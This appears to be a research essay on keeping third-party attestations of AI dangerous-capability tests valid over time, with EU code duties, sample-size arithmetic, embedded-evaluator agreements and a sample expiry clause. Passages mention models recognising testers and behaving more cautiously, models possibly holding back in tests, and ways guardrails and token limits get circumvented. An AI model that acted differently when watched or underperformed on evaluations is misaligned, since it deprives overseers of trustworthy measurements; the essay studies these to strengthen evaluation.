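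Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute, was hard to detect with any method. New chips or server software can also trigger an alert when the model has not changed.

Tests that use only the model's text have to allow for such differences too. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for substituted models while tolerating the different settings that honest providers use. One audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. But it measures how improbable each response is under the advertised model, which requires a copy of that model, so outsiders can use it only for open models. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that a text-only test can show that an endpoint doesn't match its description, but can't prove which component changed or whether the change was intentional.

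None of these methods measures capability. A shift in the log probabilities is a reason to flag the attestation, but it is not evidence that the 12% has risen. Even if the log probabilities stay the same, the developer may have opened fine-tuning access, or an outsider may have built a better scaffold.

### What only the developer knows

An outsider who detects the change on 10 April can't tell whether the developer fixed a formatting fault or trained the model on laboratory protocols. Only the developer has the training data. It also knows which customers can fine-tune the model and whether its own staff use a stronger version.

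Developers can miss changes as well. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

The evaluator therefore needs the developer to report changes, and preferably to announce them in advance. The EU code has several duties of this kind, according to the European Commission's text:

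- The developer gives the AI Office access to an updated Model Report within five business days of confirming the update.
- Each report outlines how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ in capability.
- If the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of its weights, the developer tells the AI Office within five days of learning of that involvement.

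The six-month outline would be the most useful to an evaluator. If the evaluator knew in March that a round of biology training was due in April, it could reserve time for a re-test. But these notices go to the AI Office, and the evaluator who signed the attestation may not receive them. The developer has to write the outline anyway, so sending the evaluator a copy would take little extra work.

A developer can conceal a change despite a duty to notify. Outside monitoring helps, even though it can't identify the cause of a shift. If the log probabilities shift on 10 April and no notice arrives, the evaluator can ask the developer what happened that day.

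### Quick tests between full ones

Measure 1.2 of the EU code requires developers to run lighter tests between full assessments. Developers choose when to run these tests and must justify the choice in their safety framework. Depending on the results, they may widen the assessment or repeat it in full.

These tests don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, which cover elicitation and scientific rigour. This makes them easier to run, but it also lets a developer comply by running a test too small to detect much.

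#### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the model's true success rate has risen from 12% to 17%. A *false alarm* means that the test reports a rise when there is none. *Power* is the chance that the test detects a real rise of that size. Common choices are a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If the evaluator treats the original 12% as exact, the number of tasks needed is roughly:

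n = (1.645 × √(0.12 × 0.88) + 0.842 × √(0.17 × 0.83))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 290

The value 1.645 corresponds to the false-alarm rate (one-sided, because the evaluator is looking only for a rise), and 0.842 to the power. But the 12% also came from a sample. If the two runs use separate samples of tasks, each run needs about 610 tasks.

| Rise to detect | False-alarm rate | Treatment of the 12% | Tasks needed for 80% power |
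|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 17% | 5% | Exact | About 290 |
| 12% to 17% | 5% | Sampled | About 610 per run |
| 12% to 17% | 1% | Sampled | About 990 per run |
| 12% to 30% | 5% | Sampled | About 60 per run |

With only 200 tasks in each run, the evaluator would detect a five-point rise about 41% of the time. Using the same tasks in both runs helps, because the evaluator can compare the results task by task. If 8% of tasks went from failure to success and 3% went the other way, which is also a five-point rise, about 270 tasks would be enough. These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Ten variations on one laboratory protocol provide much less information than ten unrelated problems.

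#### False alarms and missed changes

If the developer ships an update every week and the evaluator screens each one at the 5% level, the evaluator should expect 2.6 false alarms a year. If each false alarm leads to a four-week re-test, the re-tests would take about ten weeks of a team's time a year. At the 1% level there would be about one false alarm every two years, but each run would need 990 tasks. Hourly monitoring needs a level far stricter than 1%, because 8,760 checks a year at 5% would produce 438 false alarms.

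At 80% power, the evaluator also misses a five-point rise 20% of the time. If that happens with the 12% model, its true rate is 17%, still well below the danger threshold of 30%, but a model at 27% would have crossed the threshold undetected. The size of the screening test should therefore depend on how far the model is below the threshold. A 60-task test is a reasonable check for a sudden jump in a model that scores 12%, but it is almost useless for one that scores 27%.

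The code's benchmark condition for "similarly safe" models has the same weakness, though the code asks developers to allow a wide enough margin for measurement error.

### When the test changes or the model recognises it

A later score can also differ because somebody has revised the test. To account for this, the UK's AI Security Institute gives each task in its public library of tests a version such as 3-A, as Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains. The number goes up when a revision could affect scores, and the letter changes when a revision changes only how the task is run.

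In February 2026, the maintainers of MLE-Bench, a machine-learning test, moved it from version 3-A to version 4-B. One of the revisions raised the time limit per task to six minutes. If a newer model scored higher on 4-B than an older one had on 3-A, the extra time might account for some or all of the gain. To compare the models on the same version, the evaluator can run the older model on 4-B or the newer one on 3-A.

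The first option requires access to the older model, which the provider may have retired. Keeping the old test is safer, but that test won't cover newly discovered dangers. *Version Drift* recommends both a frozen set of tasks, for comparison over time, and a changing set for new risks.

Reusing the same secret tasks every week would let the developer record the questions and train on them. Measure 3.5 of the code forbids training on outside evaluators' test runs without their permission.

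Models may also recognise who is testing them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes August 2026 experiments in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones did not.

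A model can become more cautious without becoming less able, so this is only indirect evidence against an inability claim. But a model whose score rises between two tests may have recognised the first as a test and not the second. An evaluator can vary the accounts and the wording, though nobody knows how much that helps.

### What NIST's proof means for monitoring

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof in support of monitoring and updating AI security continuously. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The argument runs roughly as follows:

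1. There are infinitely many harmful prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. There are only finitely many short computer programs. Some harmful prompts are therefore so complex that no short program can produce them.
3. Suppose a fixed checker could prove this about one of those prompts. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find that prompt and print it, which contradicts step 2.
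4. Every fixed checker therefore misses some truths about harmful prompts. Vassilev concludes that some prompt will get past any fixed set of guardrails.

The last step is the weakest, because the truth that the checker can't prove is about how short a program could produce the prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without establishing that. For example, a filter that refused every prompt would be useless, but nobody could get past it. Vassilev advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and plan for quick recovery. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem, since the near-perfect success rates he cites for attacks on AI agents are reason enough to follow it.

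The result concerns guardrails, so it applies to claims that safeguards will prevent misuse. An attestation should never present such a claim as permanent, even if nothing about the system changes. But the result doesn't apply to a claim that a system is unable to do something if evaluators tested that claim without guardrails, and they can't use it to decide whether to re-test every week or every year.

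### Re-testing time and the pace of releases

The EU code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At the code's 20 business days (four weeks) per evaluation, a single team that tested for each in turn would need 16 weeks.

New models arrive about that often. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its public list on 10 April 2026 and tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If METR's dates are close to the release dates, these models came out about 16 weeks apart on average, and the gaps in the numbering suggest there were others in between. A single team would finish its round just as the next model came out, with no time to test updates to the old one. Four teams working in parallel could finish in four weeks.

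The number of qualified teams is therefore the main constraint. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 of the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Developers did 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators worked with several developers, so two releases in the same month may compete for the same testers. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, warns that the capacity to check AI systems isn't growing as fast as their capabilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Such tools would speed up screening, but they can't replace secret tests of dangerous capabilities.

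### Access after release

Re-testing also requires access to the current model. Measure 3.5 of the EU code applies for as long as a model is on the market. Under it, developers give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need this last version to repeat an inability test. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules.

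The code exempts a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, so an evaluator who doubts that judgement may not have the access to check it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that the code also doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means, and that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time.

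A developer may also delay publication of an evaluator's findings for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. If the evaluator noticed the retraining on 10 April and started re-testing at once, it would finish around 8 May, but readers might not see the result until 19 June.

#### The agreements of 2026

Several developers went further in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Such a team could learn of a planned change before it happened, which would solve much of the problem of noticing changes.

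Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

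Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. The scope is a bigger limitation for capability attestations, because OpenAI's first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. There are good reasons for that focus, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise long before release. But the first phase doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a secret biology test after an update in April.

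In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Critics also doubt that evaluators who work inside a company will stay independent. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Those conditions would deal with financial pressure, but not with evaluators' reluctance to criticise people they work alongside.

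Even when an outside evaluator finds a problem promptly, the company may not visibly respond. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk by outside evaluators and found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response to 154 of them. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, but readers of an attestation could not tell.

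An agreement also has to last as long as the attestation. If the evaluator in the 12% example had four months of access from 1 March, it would lose that access on 1 July, two months before the attestation ends on 1 September. During those two months it could detect changes only from the outside, unless the developer had agreed to keep reporting them.

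## How to write expiry conditions and re-test triggers

Measure 7.2 of the EU code requires a developer to tell the AI Office under which reasonably foreseeable conditions its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. If the full report is late and the developer sends an interim one, the interim report must also list these conditions. Customers and insurers may never see them, because the code requires a published summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and that summary has to cover only the results and safeguards, at a high level. An attestation is meant for outsiders, so the evaluator should include the conditions in it.

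A foreseeable condition is still useless as a trigger if nobody can check whether it has been met, as with "the model has got better at biology". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks for an argument about what observed behaviour would make the safety case invalid. In the 12% example, "the version on sale solves 13 of 60 secret tasks" would be an observation of this kind.

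The observations that matter depend on how the model is expected to cause harm. DeepMind argued that a model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, and the reviewers responded by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. If the reviewers are right, a trigger that relies on stealth tests alone could miss a growing danger, so the evaluator should record how it expects harm to happen along with the trigger.

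### The parts of a clause

Aviation has had rules of this kind for years. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, the standard for software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft systems. A tool keeps its approval if nothing has changed. If only its environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, using an impact analysis much like the one in Common Criteria. The test is whether the change affects the link between the tool's output and the purpose of the certification, regardless of the change's size.

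Zietsman wants documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts and policies, to state which events end their validity, when they expire even if none of those events occurs, and who must start the review. An attestation needs these three parts and a few others.

The clause states its assumptions first because the rest of it refers back to them. These assumptions cover the tested configuration and who can retrain the model. They also include the claims that the tasks are good proxies and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify such assumptions unless publication would alert attackers to a new way to cause harm.

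Software can check some of these conditions. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) defines evidence as valid only if an authorised party signed it, the system passed the test, the evidence is not too old, and everything it depends on still has the same digest. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Each piece of evidence is tied to the rules for its own test, so an evaluator could rewrite the hacking clause without ending the biology one. But the check covers only declared dependencies. If the evaluator listed the model's web browser but not the search index behind it, the developer could add an archive of laboratory protocols to the index and every digest would still match.

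*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a machine-readable list of events that void an attestation. The list ordinarily includes use in a new setting, a more consequential class of actions, the removal of a critical control, new ways for agents to delegate work to each other, and any change to the model or scaffold that can alter the tested behaviour. A material change to a shared platform voids the profile of every agent built on it. Outsiders could look up whether most of these events have happened, but somebody has to judge whether a change "can alter" behaviour.

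When an event limits the attestation, the condition should specify who may still rely on it. The word "limited" alone doesn't help an insurer, whereas "continues for customers who cannot retrain the model" lets it identify which clients can still rely on the attestation.

Measured triggers need a number and someone to do the measuring. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has wording that evaluators could borrow. It calls for light tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the developer gives the model new tools or gives new teams access to it. It also calls for them before the model runs "significant internal operations", but that trigger would be harder to enforce because the developer decides what is significant.

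An attestation's last date can draw on an estimate that developers already have to write. Under Measure 1.1 of the code, they estimate a range of dates for when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. If that range starts in July, an attestation that runs until September needs a good explanation. Srivastava gives each piece of evidence a review date as well as an expiry date, which leaves time to arrange a re-test before the old result lapses.

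The clause also has to set deadlines for notices. For serious incidents, the code gives developers two days to report a major disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. Those deadlines are for reports that set out the chain of events and describe the harm. An evaluator who only has to set a flag needs just a one-sentence notice, so two days is enough for any incident.

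Finally, the clause should state what readers may do while a question is open and what evidence would resolve it. The three statuses described earlier (valid, flagged and suspended) cover the first point. The second is easy to forget, but without it a developer could offer a quick benchmark when the evaluator expected a full re-test.

The table applies these parts to the five kinds of change and to serious incidents.

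| Event | Effect on the 12% attestation | Who gives notice, and when | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Flagged after light training; void for the new version after biology training or a change of base model | Developer, two weeks before release | Short tests after light training, otherwise a full re-test |
| Fine-tuning access | Limited to the original model, for people who can't retrain it | Developer, two weeks before opening access | A test in which the evaluator fine-tunes as well as a determined customer could |
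| New tools or scaffold | Void for the new configuration if the developer ships it; flagged if an outsider publishes it | Developer before release; evaluator on learning of an outside scaffold | All 200 tasks again with the addition attached |
| Better elicitation | Flagged, then corrected back to 1 March if the method was available then | Anyone to the evaluator; evaluator to readers | All 200 tasks again with the new method, and a review of similar attestations |
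| Weight release | Void for downloaded copies | Developer, early enough for a worst-case test | A worst-case test that ends before the release |
| Serious incident | Flagged; suspended if the model did what the attestation says it can't | Developer, within two days | An investigation of what the model contributed, and a full re-test |

### Triggers for a secret test

A reader who can't see the 200 tasks can still check some triggers directly, such as whether the weights are available for download, whether the price list offers fine-tuning, or whether the attestation has passed its expiry date. The evaluator should use observable events like these wherever they are sufficient.

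Public benchmarks are the next best option. If the clause names a biology benchmark and a score, any laboratory can run the benchmark. The clause also has to fix the settings, because published scores are often hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Without fixed settings, a developer could dispute any trigger by rerunning the benchmark with a shorter time limit.

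The reader also has to believe that the public score tracks the secret one. An evaluator that has tested fifteen models on both can publish the correlation between the two sets of scores without revealing any questions. If the correlation is weak, the benchmark is a poor trigger.

Some triggers have to stay secret. Suppose the testers noticed that the model failed most tasks because it lacked one particular database. If a public clause ended the attestation when the model gained access to that database, attackers would learn what to connect. The public text can instead refer to "any biological database", while a sealed annex names the one that matters most. The evaluator or a government institute holds the annex and tells readers only whether a trigger has been met.

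Readers then have to trust that nobody rewrites the annex later, so the evaluator can publish a digest of it on 1 March. In a dispute, a court or regulator can check the annex against that digest. The annex also needs a long random string. A threshold on 200 tasks can take only 201 values, so if the digest covered only that number, anyone could work out the threshold by computing all 201 digests and comparing them with the published one.

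### What a revocation gives away

If an evaluator withdraws a biological weapons attestation in the middle of its term and nothing visible has changed, attackers can guess the reason and learn that the model is now worth trying. The developer can fix a hosted model before the withdrawal becomes public, but it can't fix weights it has already released, and attackers can learn from the notice which weights to keep.

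A neutral notice states only that the attestation is no longer in force. It conceals the reason only if the evaluator uses the same wording every time. Suppose 40 of an evaluator's attestations end early in a year, two of them because a model crossed the danger threshold. If all 40 notices are identical, readers can infer only a 5% chance that any given model crossed it. If the evaluator explains the 38 harmless cases, readers can infer that the other two models did. The drawback of uniform wording is that customers with a harmless lapse don't get the explanation they would like.

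Letting the attestation run until its routine end date reveals even less, but it leaves a false statement in place. If the evaluator finds the problem on 10 May, readers would go on relying on the attestation until 1 September. Shorter terms reduce the delay, to at most a month with monthly renewals, but readers could take a missed renewal as a sign of a problem unless renewals often fail for mundane reasons.

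Privately notifying the authorities and the developer is the fastest way to get a problem repaired and avoids alerting attackers, but if no one else is notified, insurers and customers won't know about the problem. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) instead proposes a public log where insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status at the same time.

The two can be combined if everyone gets the same status and only some people get the reason. The evaluator tells the developer and the authority at once, gives them a few days to restrict the model, and then posts the neutral notice. It publishes the reason after the repair. If the weights have been released, a repair may never be possible, and the evaluator may have to withhold the reason until better models are freely available.

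### How financial auditors withdraw a report

Auditors have long had to deal with reports that turn out to be wrong after they sign them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies. Its standard *AS 2905* covers facts that existed on the date of the report but that the auditor didn't know about.

1. The auditor has no duty to keep looking after signing. If relevant information turns up, though, the auditor must find out as soon as practicable whether it is reliable and whether the facts existed at the time.
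2. The auditor acts if the facts would have affected the report and if people who would care about them are relying on it or are likely to.
3. The client is supposed to tell those people, normally by issuing revised accounts with a revised audit report. If working out the effect will take a long investigation, the client tells them straight away not to rely on the old ones.
4. If the client refuses, the auditor informs every member of the board. The auditor then tells the client, the regulators and everyone it knows to be relying on the report that they should no longer do so.

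The standard is current. The board's staff were working on an update in January 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB staff is making rapid progress on subsequent events project* (2025). New leaders then dropped nearly all pending projects, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May. The PCAOB's November agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, has no project to change the standard.

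PCAOB's *AS 2901*, a companion standard, covers audits in which the auditor did too little work, which is the closest parallel to an AI test with weak elicitation. Under the version that applies until 15 December 2026, an auditor who discovers that it skipped a necessary procedure must carry it out promptly if the gap undermines the opinion and people still rely on the report. Under the new version, the auditor must either get the missing evidence or take the steps in AS 2905 to stop people relying on the report. The new version also makes it harder to argue that nobody relies on a report any more, because its presence in the company's latest required filing is normally enough evidence that somebody does. An AI evaluator could likewise presume that people rely on an attestation that is still on the developer's website.

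These rules are a good model for corrections. They separate whether the report was wrong from whether anyone needs to know, and they let the auditor bypass the client. Under the third step, an auditor can stop reliance on the report before knowing how large the error is.

Financial audits are a poor model for expiry. Accounts describe a company at a past date, so a factory fire the following year doesn't make them wrong, and the auditor reasonably need not keep checking for later events. The reader of an AI attestation wants to know about the system on sale today, so the expiry clause has to add a duty to watch for changes.

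The disclosure rules need adapting too. An auditor who has confirmed the facts must describe them and their effect as precisely as possible, without saying more than necessary. The auditor may leave out the details only when an uncooperative client has prevented a proper investigation, and may then state that, if the information is true, nobody should rely on the report. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator should normally issue a notice without details first, even when certain of the facts.

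### A sample clause

The clause below is an illustration for the 12% example, and no evaluator has used it. As before, the 200 tasks concern biological weapons, and the testers used a version of the model without refusals but did not fine-tune it.

1. *Claim.* Users of the company's hosted service cannot get version A past 30% on the evaluator's 200 tasks with the browser and code interpreter from the test, methods that were public on 1 March, and at most 2 million tokens per task.
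2. *Assumptions.* The service runs the weights whose digest is in the annex. Nobody outside the company can retrain or download them. The tasks are a fair stand-in for the real work, and the model did not hold back during the test.
3. *Void.* The attestation does not cover a version with a new base model, with further training on biology or laboratory work, or with a tool or data source that is missing from the annex. It does not cover any copy of the weights outside the company.
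4. *Limited.* If the company lets customers fine-tune version A, the attestation continues only for the original weights, used by people who cannot retrain them. If the company raises the token limit, to no more than 8 million per task, the last date becomes 15 June.
5. *Flagged.* The evaluator flags the attestation if
   - (a) any other training changes the weights;
   - (b) the current version solves 13 or more of 60 tasks that the evaluator draws at random each month;
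   - (c) the current version scores at least six points above version A's March result on a named public biology benchmark;
   - (d) someone publishes a method that looks better than the evaluator's; or
   - (e) the model is involved in a serious incident or near miss that concerns biology.
6. *Notice.* The company sends the evaluator a list of all changes to weights, tools, limits and access ten business days before release. It reports a serious incident or a suspected theft of the weights within two days. The evaluator updates the public status within one business day of setting or lifting a flag.
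7. *While flagged.* Readers may continue existing uses but start no new ones. A flag lasts at most six weeks from the first unresolved event and then becomes a suspension.
8. *Restoration.* After event 5(a), the evaluator can lift the flag if the new version stays below the limits in 5(b) and 5(c). In every other case, the evaluator reruns all 200 tasks on the version then on sale, with the best methods then public.
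9. *Last date.* The attestation ends on 1 September, whatever has or hasn't happened.

The threshold is 13 of the 60 tasks because an unchanged model has less than a 3% chance of solving at least that many in a given month, while a model that has reached 30% has more than a 90% chance. The date of 15 June comes from the test with 8 million tokens, in which the model solved 34 of the 200 tasks, or 17%. Chance could account for about 5 more points, which leaves a gap of roughly 8 points to 30%. At the invented rate of 2 points a month, the model would close that gap in just under four months.

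#### 14 April: shorter answers

The company trains the model to answer more briefly, as in the earlier example, and gives two weeks' notice. The evaluator uses that time to run 60 tasks and the public benchmark on the new version. The model solves 8 of the tasks, and its biology score hardly changes. The evaluator adds the new digest to the annex and can lift the flag on the day of release.

#### 20 May: fine-tuning for approved customers

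Condition 4 limits the attestation on the day fine-tuning access opens. An insurer that covers twenty of the company's customers asks which of them have signed up for fine-tuning. It treats the model as untested for those customers and keeps covering the others on the old terms.

#### 8 June: a better method

A university team shows large gains on public biology tasks with a prompting method published in February. The evaluator sets a flag and reruns the 200 tasks with the method. On 6 July it gets a result of 40 tasks, or 20%.

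The claim in condition 1 still holds, because 20% is below 30%. But the method was public on 1 March, so the evaluator has to issue a correction. The case meets both parts of the auditors' test, because insurers are relying on the attestation and the higher score would have changed it.

The original end date was also wrong. From a starting score of 20%, with 5.5 points allowed for chance, the margin would have run out around 8 May. Readers who relied on the attestation over the next month, until the flag went up, had no margin left. The new result does support the original end date, but barely. Growth of 2 points a month would bring the upper estimate to just over 29% by 1 September.

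At a 20% solve rate, the model would solve at least 13 of 60 tasks by chance in about four months out of ten, so trigger 5(b) no longer works. The clause should give the evaluator the right to reset the triggers after a correction. With the solve rate this close to the threshold, the evaluator should also run all 200 tasks each month.

#### 20 July: a jump with no announced change

The July run gives 66 tasks, or 33%. The company had extended the browser's search index to a paid archive of laboratory protocols and hadn't considered this a tool change. The archive isn't in the annex, so under condition 3 the attestation stopped covering the service on the day the company connected the archive.

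The evaluator tells the company and the authority the same day, and the company disconnects the archive. But until the July run, readers could not have known that the attestation no longer applied, and condition 3 helps only once somebody has found the cause of a jump. If finding the cause had taken weeks, the evaluator could only have set a flag under the clause in the meantime, and existing uses could have continued. A sensible revision would suspend the attestation at once if a full run reaches 30%, whatever the cause, and the public notice would state only that it is no longer in force.

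### Loopholes, vague words and incentives

The worst loophole is in the token limit. A customer can split one task into four runs and paste the notes from one into the next, so the limit of 2 million tokens per task only stops people who don't think of this. The 17% result with 8 million tokens is a better starting point, and the last date should have been 15 June from the beginning. A customer willing to paste notes twenty times could use even more tokens. The evaluator should therefore set the budget by what an attacker could afford, regardless of the product's settings.

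The condition "further training on biology" is vague, because almost any large collection of text contains some biology, and a company could call a dataset with 2% laboratory protocols "general science". A better clause could name a keyword filter, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to clean training data, and void the attestation if the filter catches more than a stated number of tokens in the new material.

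The digest, by contrast, is too strict. It changes if the company stores the same weights in a different format to save memory, even though the model may behave almost identically. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* allows exceptions to exact matching only if they are written into the policy, where a reviewer can question them.

Condition 5(d) depends on whether a method "looks better" to the evaluator, which may be reluctant to recognize an improvement, so outsiders should be able to force a decision. If an outside laboratory shows a gain of, say, ten points on a named set of public tasks, the evaluator should have ten business days to either set the flag or publish its reasons for refusing.

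The code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A broad reading includes every suspicious question about a virus, but a company that reads the definition narrowly may never report a near miss. The company could instead report each account it closes over requests about biological weapons, because it can count those closures.

The developer's incentives are harder to fix with wording. A company would rather let its attestation lapse than pay for a test it expects to fail, and neutral notices make a lapse and a failed test look the same to outsiders. The authority should therefore receive the actual reason for every lapse. The evaluator could also publish yearly totals for each reason, provided it tests enough models that the totals don't identify any one of them.

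A company can also stall by withholding access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. The sample clause would then count a missed monthly run as a failed one. The evaluator should choose the day of each run at random so that the company can't plan to release its riskier updates the day after.

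The company could also go to a rival evaluator, which might sign a new attestation with an easier test and a later end date while the first one is still flagged. Evaluators can make this harder by agreeing to post every flag in a shared public log and to sign nothing about a model until its open flags are resolved.
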